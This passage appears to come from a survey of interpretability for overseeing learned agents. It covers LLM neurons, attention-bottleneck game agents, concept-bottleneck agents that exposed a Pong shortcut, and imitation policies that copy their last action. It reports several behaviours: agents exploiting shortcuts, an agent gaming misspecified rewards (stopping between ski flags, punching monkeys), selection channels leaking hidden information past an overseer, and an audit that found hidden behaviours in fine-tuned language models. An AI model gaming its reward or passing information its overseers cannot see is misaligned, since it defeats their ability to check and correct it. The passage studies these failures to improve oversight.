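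*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates a language model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

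Using a description to make forecasts is a stricter test of whether it is right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. An overseer could test descriptions of an agent's code in the same way, by asking people to use them to predict the code's values in new situations.

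Readable neurons don't make a large network easy to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell with model size, but not enough to offset the growth in total neurons. A bottleneck could help because all the agent's current information must pass through one small place where an overseer can look.

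Readable parts can already help people who check models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in language models given extra training. The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained for that task at detecting harmful text.

These studies examined hidden neurons in large language and image models, and the numbers in RPC's code are a different kind of unit. The encoder that produces the code for HalfCheetah does contain ordinary neurons, but only 512, in two layers. A researcher could describe every neuron, trace which ones affect the two active numbers, and check the result by changing one measurement of the robot's body at a time. Eysenbach and colleagues didn't attempt this, so their experiments show that the code is small but don't show that anyone can interpret it.

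## An agent that sees ten patches of the screen

If an agent's narrow channel consists of places in the picture instead of unlabelled numbers, a person can at least look at the same places. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built such an agent for two video games. In CarRacing it steers a car around a track seen from above, and in DoomTakeCover it moves left and right to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room.

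### How the patches vote

The agent shrinks each frame to 96 × 96 pixels and slides a window of 7 × 7 pixels across it in steps of 4, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 overlapping patches. It converts each patch's 147 colour values into two short lists of four numbers, a key and a query. With the keys in a table K and the queries in a table Q, it then compares every patch with every other:

A = softmax(KQᵀ / √147).

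The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so row i shows how patch i divides one vote among all the patches. The sum of column j is the number of votes patch j receives.

The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes and passes the positions of their centres to a controller, a small network with 16 memory units that chooses the action. An ordered list of ten positions out of 529 can carry at most about 90 bits, while the frame holds about 221,000. The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable parameters, compared with 4.7 million in an earlier agent that solved both games.

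An agent that sorts patches and discards most of them is hard to train with gradients, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score best.

The controller receives each patch's position but not its contents, so it can't distinguish a fireball from a piece of wall at the same position. It can still play well because the vote and the controller evolved together. If the vote reliably picks out fireballs, their positions may be all the controller needs.

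### What a discarded patch can still do

Soft attention discards no patches, so later layers can amplify a patch's small contribution. If a patch has a weight of 0.01 and a later layer multiplies its contribution by 100, the patch has the same effect as if its weight were 1. A dark area on a soft attention map is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores that part of the screen.

The ten-patch agent comes with a stronger guarantee. If someone repaints a discarded patch and the list of ten positions stays the same, the controller receives the same input, so with the same memory it takes the same action. This follows from how the parts connect, whatever the agent has learned.

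But repainting a discarded patch can change the list, because every patch votes. The table shows three patches, of which the agent keeps one.

| Voter | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, as it was | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C, repainted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Patch A initially gets more votes than patch B, 1.5 to 1.2. After someone repaints patch C, B leads by 1.7 to 1.0. An overseer would see first A and then B highlighted, but never C, even though repainting C caused the change. In the full agent, 98% of the votes come from the 519 discarded patches.

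Other systems that select parts of their input have the same gap, and training can exploit it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines an image classifier in which one network selects a single pixel of a handwritten digit and a second network names the digit from that pixel. The second network was right 96% of the time because the first had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. A choice among 784 pixels can carry 9.6 bits, more than enough to identify one of ten digits.

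Jethani and colleagues also proved that such systems can leave out inputs that only determine where to look next. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is high, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient will die, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selecting network can use the troponin level to choose the right image without ever highlighting troponin, even though every prediction depends on it.

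Something similar happens with text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examined models that highlight some words in a text and classify the text from those words. A separate classifier, given only the pattern of highlighting without the words, predicted the models' decisions better than a baseline.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) shows that a selection leaks nothing about the rest of the input if and only if its probability depends solely on the values of the selected parts. The paper presents a method that selects parts in steps, bases each step only on what it has already selected, and never reverses a choice, and it proves that this method has no leakage.

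The ten-patch agent doesn't meet this condition, and meeting it would have a drawback. The agent would have to look first at the same place in every frame, since it would have no information yet. It would find a fireball in an unexpected corner only if its search happened to lead there. The vote can react to something new anywhere on the screen because it uses every patch, which is also why it leaks information about the discarded ones.

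### Altered scenes

Tang and colleagues' agent averaged 914 in CarRacing, where a score above 900 counts as solving the game, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, where the threshold is 750. The earlier agent, a "world model" that compresses each frame into a code, scored 906 and 1,092. Scores in DoomTakeCover vary so much between games that the difference there could easily be due to chance.

The agents differed far more when the researchers altered the scenery without retraining them. The researchers compared their agent with three others: a rerun of the world model, a large network trained by a genetic algorithm, and one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They didn't run the last two on the altered versions of DoomTakeCover.

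| Scene | Ten patches | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black vertical bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
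| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

The world model has a bottleneck too, but its code has to hold enough information to reconstruct the whole frame. Tang and colleagues think that it therefore stores scenery irrelevant to the task, and that changes to the scenery then disrupt its controller. If so, what a bottleneck learns to keep matters at least as much as how narrow it is.

These tests favour the ten-patch agent because they changed the surroundings but not the objects that the agent uses. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that the agent could do as badly as other agents, or worse, if those objects looked different.

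### A second lane, a cat and a noisy background

When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the car stopped and the patches settled on the cat's white belly. The online version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes a similar failure with footage of a fighting game.

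The design helps explain these failures. Once the vote picks patches on the cat, the controller receives only their ten positions, so it can't tell that they aren't on a road. The lit patches were useful to an overseer because they showed where the agent had gone wrong. They would have been less useful for predicting the failure, because an overseer who saw patches along the edge of a road couldn't tell that a cat would get more votes.

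The agent also failed when random noise replaced the grass, scoring −58. Tang and colleagues then trained new agents on the noisy background and varied the number of patches.

| Patches kept | Score with a noisy background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 |
| 10 | 577 |
| 20 | 660 |

All of these agents attended only to the noise. According to the online version, the researchers tried fewer patches in case this forced the agent to look at the road, but it didn't, and the score fell. Limiting what an agent can use more tightly doesn't by itself make it attend to the right things.

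The controller apparently learned to steer away from the lit patches. These marked areas off the road, so the car could follow the gap between them. The agent still depended on the road, through patches that it discarded. An overseer who assumed the agent was steering towards the lit patches would have been wrong.

### The portrait and the fireballs

In normal conditions, most of the lit patches look sensible. In CarRacing they follow the edge of the road and shift to a bend before the car turns. In DoomTakeCover they fall on fireballs and, near a corner, on the wall.

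The DoomTakeCover agent also attends to the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait of the player's character. Tang and colleagues suspect that it uses the portrait, which stays in the same place, as a reference point for judging a fireball's distance. Someone who saw the portrait highlighted probably wouldn't guess this, and might suppose that the agent was checking the character's health.

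Later work also casts doubt on the fireballs. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) replaced the square patches with regions of similar colour. Their agent reduces each frame to at most eight colours and treats every connected area of one colour as a region. It describes each region by 11 numbers, such as its colour, size and shape, and then uses self-attention to rank the regions. The main version selects only the top-ranked region and gives the controller the position of its centre.

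Pinto and Tavares had less computing power, so they reran the ten-patch agent with half the population, half the generations and half the games per evaluation.

| | Ten patches, rerun | One region | Ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 3,667 | 1,406 | 2,671 |
| Average candidates per frame in CarRacing | 529 | 12.6 | Not reported |
| CarRacing score | 889 | 910 | Not reported |
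| DoomTakeCover score | 959 | 931 | 1,193 |

In CarRacing, the one-region agent watches the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. This behavior is easy to see on the screen and makes sense once explained, but few people would predict it.

In DoomTakeCover, the one-region agent ignores the fireballs. It watches the monster furthest to the right and sways from side to side. This works because the monsters aim at where the agent is now, so a fireball misses if the agent keeps moving. Reducing the screen to eight colours removes the fireballs before the vote, so they can't affect which region is selected. This is stronger evidence that the agent ignores them than just finding that the selected region doesn't contain them.

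The one-region agent did about as well as the ten-patch agent, which highlights the fireballs. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the ten-patch agent may also be swaying and ignoring the fireballs' positions. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, since two different strategies can work equally well. But it remains possible, because the guarantee rules out only direct use of the discarded patches. The controller may not use all ten patches it receives, so a highlighted patch is only something the agent could be relying on.

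The controller also has memory, so its actions can depend on patch positions from earlier frames. The patches highlighted when the agent swerves may therefore not include the cause.

### A mask chosen before the image arrives

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) adds attention to DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its surroundings and practises on those predictions. DreamerV3 normally learns by reconstructing whole images, which rewards it for storing the background. TaskSense divides each 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and multiplies the pixels in each cell by a number between 0 and 1. The agent has to reconstruct only the resulting masked image.

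A small network chooses the mask from the agent's internal state at the previous step, so the current image cannot affect which of its parts get through. This closes the gap in the ten-patch agent's guarantee for the current frame, but earlier images can still influence the mask through the internal state.

However, the mask is soft when the agent is in use, so a cell with a value of 0.05 is dim but still present. TaskSense also gives its encoder the mask, so that the encoder can distinguish a dark object from a dimmed bright one. Dividing a dimmed pixel by its mask value would recover the original, so the agent may still be able to use what is in a cell that looks dark on the map.

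Training penalises the average size of the mask values, which the agent could reduce by dimming everything. To prevent that, Islam and Huber also train it to work out its last action from the change between successive masked images. In images from a running-robot task, attention falls on the robot's legs with this extra training and spreads out without it.

Across six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. When the background was a different photograph at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. TaskSense's lower average with plain backgrounds came mainly from two running tasks. In one of them, Walker Run, it scored 474 to DreamerV3's 724, so the mask may sometimes remove or distort something useful.

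The pictures are the only evidence about what the attention means. Islam and Huber also point out that the features that reveal an agent's actions may not be the ones that matter for its long-term reward. A robot's legs reveal a lot about its last action, while a distant obstacle reveals almost nothing. The six tasks contain no obstacles, so this weakness couldn't show up in them.

### Checking a map by changing the scene

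Researchers have often read attention and importance maps as explanations without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on such maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a map highlighted a tunnel through the wall. This fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting didn't reliably move with the tunnel.

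In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, so the display affected its behaviour. But the maps barely changed, and they were little help in predicting how much each alteration would hurt performance. The researchers also found no consistent link between the highlighting of enemies and their distance from the player, although the maps had seemed to highlight enemies that came close. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

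These were mostly maps that researchers compute after training, unlike the ten patches, which are a selection built into the agent. Such maps have misled observers in other games, including Pong, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes their use with game-playing agents as mainly exploratory.

Attention inside large robot models has similar problems. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They argue that attention weights indicate where a model focuses but not whether its actions depend on those regions. So they blur random parts of the image and measure how much the chosen action changes. They report that robots whose actions depend more on irrelevant regions, by this measure, generalise less well to new conditions.

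*ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of mapping which parts of an image a robot model relies on. The researchers trained the model on four precise tasks, such as plugging in a connector, and marked the regions that mattered in sample images. The model's own attention scored only 16.3% for alignment with these regions. The researchers then blurred small areas, measured how much worse the model became at predicting the correct action, and trained a second network to predict which areas mattered most. That network's map of the same model scored 40.3%, so the attention map had apparently understated how much the model relied on the marked regions.

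Zhu and colleagues then trained the robot model to match its attention to the new map. Its alignment rose to 35.7%, and its average success rate rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. Correcting an attention map can therefore be worthwhile even if the map was initially a poor description.

Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring produces images the game could never show, and a network may react to them strangely. Moving an object within the game avoids this problem. For the ten-patch agent in DoomTakeCover, someone could shift the portrait a little and see whether the agent misjudges its dodges, or change a fireball's path and see whether the agent moves differently. Tang and colleagues don't report either test, so it is still a guess that the agent uses the portrait to judge distance, or that it uses the fireballs at all.

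## Pong: the agent that watched its opponent

Someone who sees a highlighted patch still has to guess what the agent uses it for. A concept bottleneck leaves less to guess because the agent must base its decisions on features that people have named, such as the height of a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), describes such agents for nine Atari games. These agents exposed a shortcut in Pong, one of the simplest of the nine.

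In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. A player wins a point when the other misses, and the first to reach 21 wins the game. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights while a random agent played 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels that a paddle can cover, estimating it from the opponent's paddle typically gives an error of about 4 pixels. The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can return most balls by staying level with its opponent. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle easier to follow. Both heights take about the same number of bits to record, so penalizing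 an agent for the bits it uses would give it little reason to prefer the ball.

### From the screen to a decision tree

The concept-bottleneck agents, called SCoBots, start with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, size, colour, and position in the current and previous frames. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. An action selector then uses these named quantities to choose a move.

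The selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. Delfosse and colleagues then train a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree plays the game. Each branch of the tree compares a number with a threshold. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right in one situation because the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is greater than 15 pixels.

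Leaving out the relations lowered the trees' scores in six of the nine games, but clearly lowered the networks' scores in only one. A network can subtract one position from another itself, but a tree that compares one number at a time can only approximate the difference with many branches.

After 20 million frames of training each, the tree averaged 17.2 points in Pong and an ordinary agent that learned from pixels averaged 16.4. The tree had some advantage, because the researchers read the objects from the game's memory instead of training a network to find them in the image.

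### What the importance maps hid

Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one moment in Pong and found that the agent's move depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

Importance maps of the ordinary agents had not revealed this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays sensibly. But a map shows only where the important objects are, not how the agent uses them. An agent that lines up with the ball and watches the opponent to aim its shots could produce the same map as one that lines up with the opponent and uses the ball only for timing. Their trees would differ, because a tree shows which objects' positions it compares.

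*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracked such maps during training in custom versions of Pong. The agents' measured attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then the opponent's paddle, and finally their own paddle, at about the time their play improved. This order doesn't show what an agent does with the opponent's paddle either.

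However, the tree and the maps describe different agents. The tree exactly describes its own moves, but it is only a clue to what an agent trained on pixels might be doing. The researchers therefore had to test the ordinary agents by changing the game.

### Hiding the opponent, then stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues tested agents on two altered versions of Pong that the agents had not trained on. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

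When the opponent was invisible, the trees and the ordinary agents both did about as badly as random play. The researchers concluded that both had depended on the opponent's paddle. This test has the same weakness as blurring part of an image, because the normal game never shows a screen without an opponent. The stationary opponent is a better test because every object stays visible, and the opponent's paddle now gives the wrong height while the ball is approaching the agent.

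### Deleting the opponent

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent fixed the problem. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could play against an invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

Deleting the opponent's paddle from the object list gives a stronger assurance than the score does. If the list is accurate, the agent can't follow a paddle whose position it never receives. As with the bird and its background, we couldn't detect this improvement by measuring mutual information in normal games, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

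In this case the concept bottleneck showed what the agent relied on, and a person could use that to correct it. But the bottleneck didn't make the agent rely on the right thing. Before the correction, the tree followed the opponent even though the ball's position was one of its clearly named inputs. The researchers had to know that the ball is what matters and judge that an agent could play well without seeing its opponent. In many tasks, deleting a misleading input would also remove useful information.

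Delfosse and colleagues also tried a less drastic remedy, giving agents extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either.

Such corrections can go wrong. In the skiing game, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they also had to add a reward for speed. In another game, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but the tree showed that the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. Deleting an input wouldn't have solved this, because punching monkeys earned more points. After the researchers changed the reward, the agent completed the level.

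Following one path through a tree is also easier than understanding the whole tree. Delfosse and colleagues suggest shallower trees as future work. They inspected and corrected the agents themselves, so their study doesn't show how well other people could find such problems or predict an agent's moves.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Deleting the opponent works only if the remaining entries contain no information about it. In a concept bottleneck, leakage means an entry carries information beyond its label.

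Suppose a network outputs the ball's height as a 32-bit number. An Atari screen has 210 lines, so the height needs only about 7.7 bits, which leaves up to 24 bits for other information. The network could output 120.0 when the opponent is high and 120.3 when it is low. A person reading the entry would see a ball at a height of about 120 in both cases, but the part that chooses the action could use the difference. Deleting the entry for the opponent wouldn't remove the information about the opponent from the ball's entry.

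This leakage can develop when the network that fills in the concepts and the part that chooses actions train together, because training then favours passing on any extra information that raises the reward. Rounding the height to whole pixels would remove most of the spare capacity. SCoBots train the two parts separately, so the network isn't rewarded for passing on extra information. Their relations are also fixed formulas, which can't learn to encode extra information. Some other concept-based agents have an extra layer that passes unlabelled information straight to the part that chooses actions. Delfosse and colleagues leave this layer out to keep the decisions understandable.

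Even with separate training, a network that learns to locate the ball in normal games might estimate its height from the opponent's paddle, because the ball flickers. The tree would look right, with an entry labeled "ball", but the agent would still be following its opponent. To check for this, someone could move the opponent's paddle in the image and see whether the ball's reported height changes.

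The experiments don't test for either problem, because the object list came from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues did simulate a poor detector by dropping 5% of objects and adding random errors of about 3 pixels. Agents with a neural selector learned about as well as before in every game except the kangaroo game. But random errors carry no information about the opponent, so this result is weak evidence about leakage.

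### Keeping the picture but hiding the background

A person may not need to name the concepts and delete the misleading one. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, kept the image but blacked out everything outside the boxes around objects. They compared four versions:

- Object masks keep the original pixels inside each box.
- Binary masks fill every box with white.
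- Class masks give each type of object its own uniform shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

They also trained agents on ordinary pixels and on a compact list of object properties. All the agents trained on normal Pong. The last column gives scores when the game repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time.

| Input | Normal game | Invisible opponent | Stationary opponent | Stationary opponent, random repeats |
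|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | Not reported | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Object masks | 21 | 21 | 20 | 12.1 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 21 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Class masks | 21 | 21 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Planes | 21 | 21 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| List of properties | 21 | −20.9 | −21 | −19.3 |

The agents were indistinguishable in the normal game, but those given the most compact and readable input learned the worst shortcut. The ranking of the masks is less certain because each input had only three training runs, the scores varied widely, and planes did better than object masks when the game repeated actions at random.

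Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing the shortcut doesn't require a symbolic list of concepts. They attribute this partly to the masked agents' convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels first and so favours relations between things that are close together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen, so the network may have steered the agents towards the ball.

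The ordinary agent did badly with the same kind of network as the agent that sees masks, so the network can't be the whole explanation. Mainly the input differs between these two agents, so the input probably explains most of the difference in their results. The agent that reads the list also has a different kind of network, without the bias towards nearby pixels, so a difference between its results and the mask agent's could come from the input or the network.

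The planes show the type, position and size of each object, which is most of what the list contains. Yet the agent with planes scored 33 points more against the stationary opponent, so the number of bits doesn't explain the difference between masks and the list either. The difference must come from the layout of the information or the network that reads it.

The learning method may matter too. The C51 agent also learns from ordinary pixels, but it estimates a range of possible future rewards. It scored 18 against the stationary opponent, but its score fell to about 1 with random repeats.

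The masked agents relied less on the shortcut, but nobody could have learned this by inspecting them, because the opponent's paddle was still in the picture. Only the altered games showed that the agents could play without it.

Hiding the background can also remove information an agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks hide the riverbanks. Masked agents still scored about 8,000 in the normal game, as much as the ordinary agent, apparently because they had memorised the river's course while playing. When the researchers replaced the river with a straight one, the masked agents scored between 2,700 and 2,950, and the ordinary agent scored about 6,700.

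### Measuring positions from the player

A follow-up from October 2026, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, helps separate the effect of the network from that of the input. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues gave agents a list of objects in two forms. The first gives each object's position on the screen. The second subtracts the position and velocity of a chosen object, usually the player. If the ball is at height 120 and the agent's paddle is at 100, the second form gives the ball's height as 20. This number stays the same if the whole picture shifts.

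They tried each form with a simple fully connected network and with a transformer, which can relate any object in the list to any other. The table shows average Pong scores after training on the normal game.

| Input | Network | Normal game | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the screen | Fully connected | 18 | −19 |
| Positions on the screen | Transformer | 18 | −20 |
| Positions relative to the player | Fully connected | 18 | 18 |
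| Positions relative to the player | Transformer | 13 | 14 |
| Ordinary pixels | Convolutional | 17 | 17 |

Changing how the list describes positions prevented the collapse without any change to the network. So a list of objects can work without a convolutional network, and the bad results in 2025 aren't evidence against every compact input.

Relative positions don't reliably prevent this, though. The SCoBots' tree could have used the distance between the ball and its own paddle, but it used the distance between the paddles. Derstroff and colleagues don't explain why their agents avoided this problem. They also tested only the invisible opponent in Pong, so their agents might still follow the opponent's paddle when it is visible.

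The result for ordinary pixels conflicts with the 2024 study, in which similar agents did no better than random play when the opponent disappeared. The later agents trained for twice as many frames and with different software, but neither study shows whether these differences explain the conflict. An overseer therefore can't assume that two agents share a shortcut just because they have the same kind of input and learned the same game.

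The relative list also depends on which reference object a person chooses. In a game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues' transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with positions given relative to the player, but only 1.4 with positions given relative to a fixed landmark. The landmark version also included the other objects' positions, but in a form that was much harder for the agent to use.

### Easier games, lower scores

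Keeping Pong's opponent still is one of many changes that should make an Atari game easier, or at least no harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on 32 such changes across 17 games. Some changes altered only colours, while others stopped enemies or removed dangers.

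For comparison, the researchers had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games, then play the original and a changed version. Average scores rose in the changed version of 13 games. They fell slightly in a bank-robbing game, where the change added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

The six kinds of agent that learned from pixels mostly did much worse in the changed games. Against Pong's stationary opponent, five of them scored between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, has a larger network and scored 6, down from 9 in the normal game. But IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people had played.

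Agents with object-based inputs coped well with changes in appearance but not reliably with changes in the rules. In the earlier masking study by Blüml and colleagues, changing the fighters' colours in a boxing game cut the ordinary agent's score from 96 to −2. The agent that used binary masks, which remove colour, scored 99 before the change and 96 after it. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the same masked agent scored 33 with moving traffic and 0 when all the cars had stopped.

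SCoBots' decision trees held up better than most. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues report that the trees lost less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games, though they also often failed when the rules changed. Using relative positions may help with some of these failures. In a version of Freeway with stopped cars, Derstroff and colleagues' agents scored 32 when they used relative positions, and 0 and 8 when they used screen positions.

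Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence of shortcuts, since people find the changed games no harder. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a lower score doesn't identify the shortcut. An agent may also fail because it has never seen a similar situation and hasn't learned how to act in it. In Pong, the tree suggested which object to test, and the altered game tested it. For the chicken, someone would still have to find out whether the agent was waiting for a gap between moving cars or had never learned what to do when nothing moves.

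## Imitation-learned controllers: copying the last action, and rationing what a robot sees

Drivers and robots mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a policy that learns by imitation can find a shortcut in its own recent behaviour, just as the agents in Pong found one on the screen. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

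### The car that never starts

Their example is a car waiting at a red light. In the recording, the expert driver brakes at every step until the light turns green and then presses the throttle at every step. A policy that repeats the expert's last action matches the recording at every step but one. On the road there is no expert to copy, so the policy repeats its own last action, which was to brake, and the car never starts.

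A policy can copy its last action even if it isn't given a list of past actions. One camera image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so designers often supply several recent images. The difference between the last two can reveal what the car was just doing.

Testing on recordings held back from training doesn't catch the fault, because copying the last action works there too. Policies given a history of observations often match new recordings better but perform worse when they are in control.

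A penalty on information does little to discourage copying in this example. Suppose the expert brakes half the time and changes action once in every 100 steps. Passing on the colour of the light takes 1 bit, and so does passing on the last action. The light determines the next action, while the last action leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The bottleneck objective therefore favours the light by only 0.08 bits, however large the penalty per bit. A network that misread the light 2% of the time would have 0.14 bits of uncertainty and would do better by copying the last action.

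Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about training error in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. If the expert changes action rarely enough, a policy that copies the last action can make fewer errors on the recordings than the policy that would perform best in use, so training favours the copier. They note that the argument isn't rigorous, since a third policy might beat the copier on the recordings and also perform well in use.

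### Predictable because something is wrong

The 2020 study tested imitators on six simulated robots. The imitators received the robot's joint positions at two successive steps but not its speeds. Wen and colleagues measured copying by training a small network to forecast each robot's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the imitator's actions were easier to forecast than the expert's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.00860 for the expert.

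The table shows four of the robots before and after the remedy described below. All figures are percentages of the expert's value.

| Robot | Forecast error, plain imitator | Reward, plain imitator | Forecast error, after remedy | Reward, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 61% | 55% | 94% |
| Walker2d | 19% | 24% | 124% | 53% |
| Hopper | 12% | 16% | 26% | 61% |
| Humanoid | 3% | 11% | 19% | 14% |

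The easier an imitator was to forecast relative to its expert, the less of the expert's reward it earned. A difficult task could cause both. A robot that falls over and lies still is also easy to forecast, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving. But in one failure that looks just like copying the last action, a Walker2d imitator kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it to stay upright, and fell.

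Predictability is a symptom of the fault in these imitators. They weren't rewarded for it, whereas RPC's agents were rewarded for being predictable to their own model. An overseer who judged policies by how well past actions forecast the next one would prefer the worst imitators. Comparing an imitator with its expert is more useful, because an imitator that is much more predictable than its expert has probably stopped responding to something. But being less predictable isn't a goal in itself. After the remedy, the Walker2d imitator was harder to forecast than the expert but earned only about half as much reward.

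### Removing only the misleading part

Removing all information about the last action from the policy's internal code can stop the policy from copying that action, but it also removes information the policy needs, because the last action and the next one are usually similar. One can do this by training a second network, called an adversary, to guess the last action from the code, and training the encoder to make the adversary fail.

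Wen and colleagues therefore also show the adversary the correct next action. The encoder is then not rewarded for hiding information that the two actions share, because the adversary already has it. In the red-light example, a code that means "brake" is harmless while the car should keep braking, since the next action gives the same information. When the light turns green, the correct next action is to press the throttle, and the code must not reveal that the last action was to brake. Formally, the encoder maximises the conditional entropy H(last action | code, next action).

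They add a variational bottleneck to discourage other superfluous information. The encoder and the policy together minimise

error in the next action + λ KL(p(z|x) || m(z)) − α × (adversary's error),

where λ and α are weights. The policy receives a noisy code, while the adversary receives the code's mean.

Separate experiments with each part show how much the bottleneck contributes. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

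| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 275 | 363 | −38 | 1,300 |
| Two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 | 1,750 |
| With bottleneck alone | 473 | 962 | 1,260 | 2,030 |
| With targeted removal alone | 683 | 929 | 1,260 | 1,970 |
| With both | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | 2,150 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | 2,348 |

The bottleneck alone raised the reward on every robot except Reacher, a simple arm and one of the six tested. Wen and colleagues conclude that targeted removal is the most important part, since on most tasks it does nearly as well alone as with the bottleneck. But the bottleneck alone did about as well as targeted removal alone on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Targeted removal was clearly better on Hopper, where combining the two also helped most.

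Controllers trained with the bottleneck and an adversary that doesn't see the next action scored 322 on Hopper and 795 on HalfCheetah, worse than with the bottleneck alone. But on Walker2d they scored 1,310, as good as the full method.

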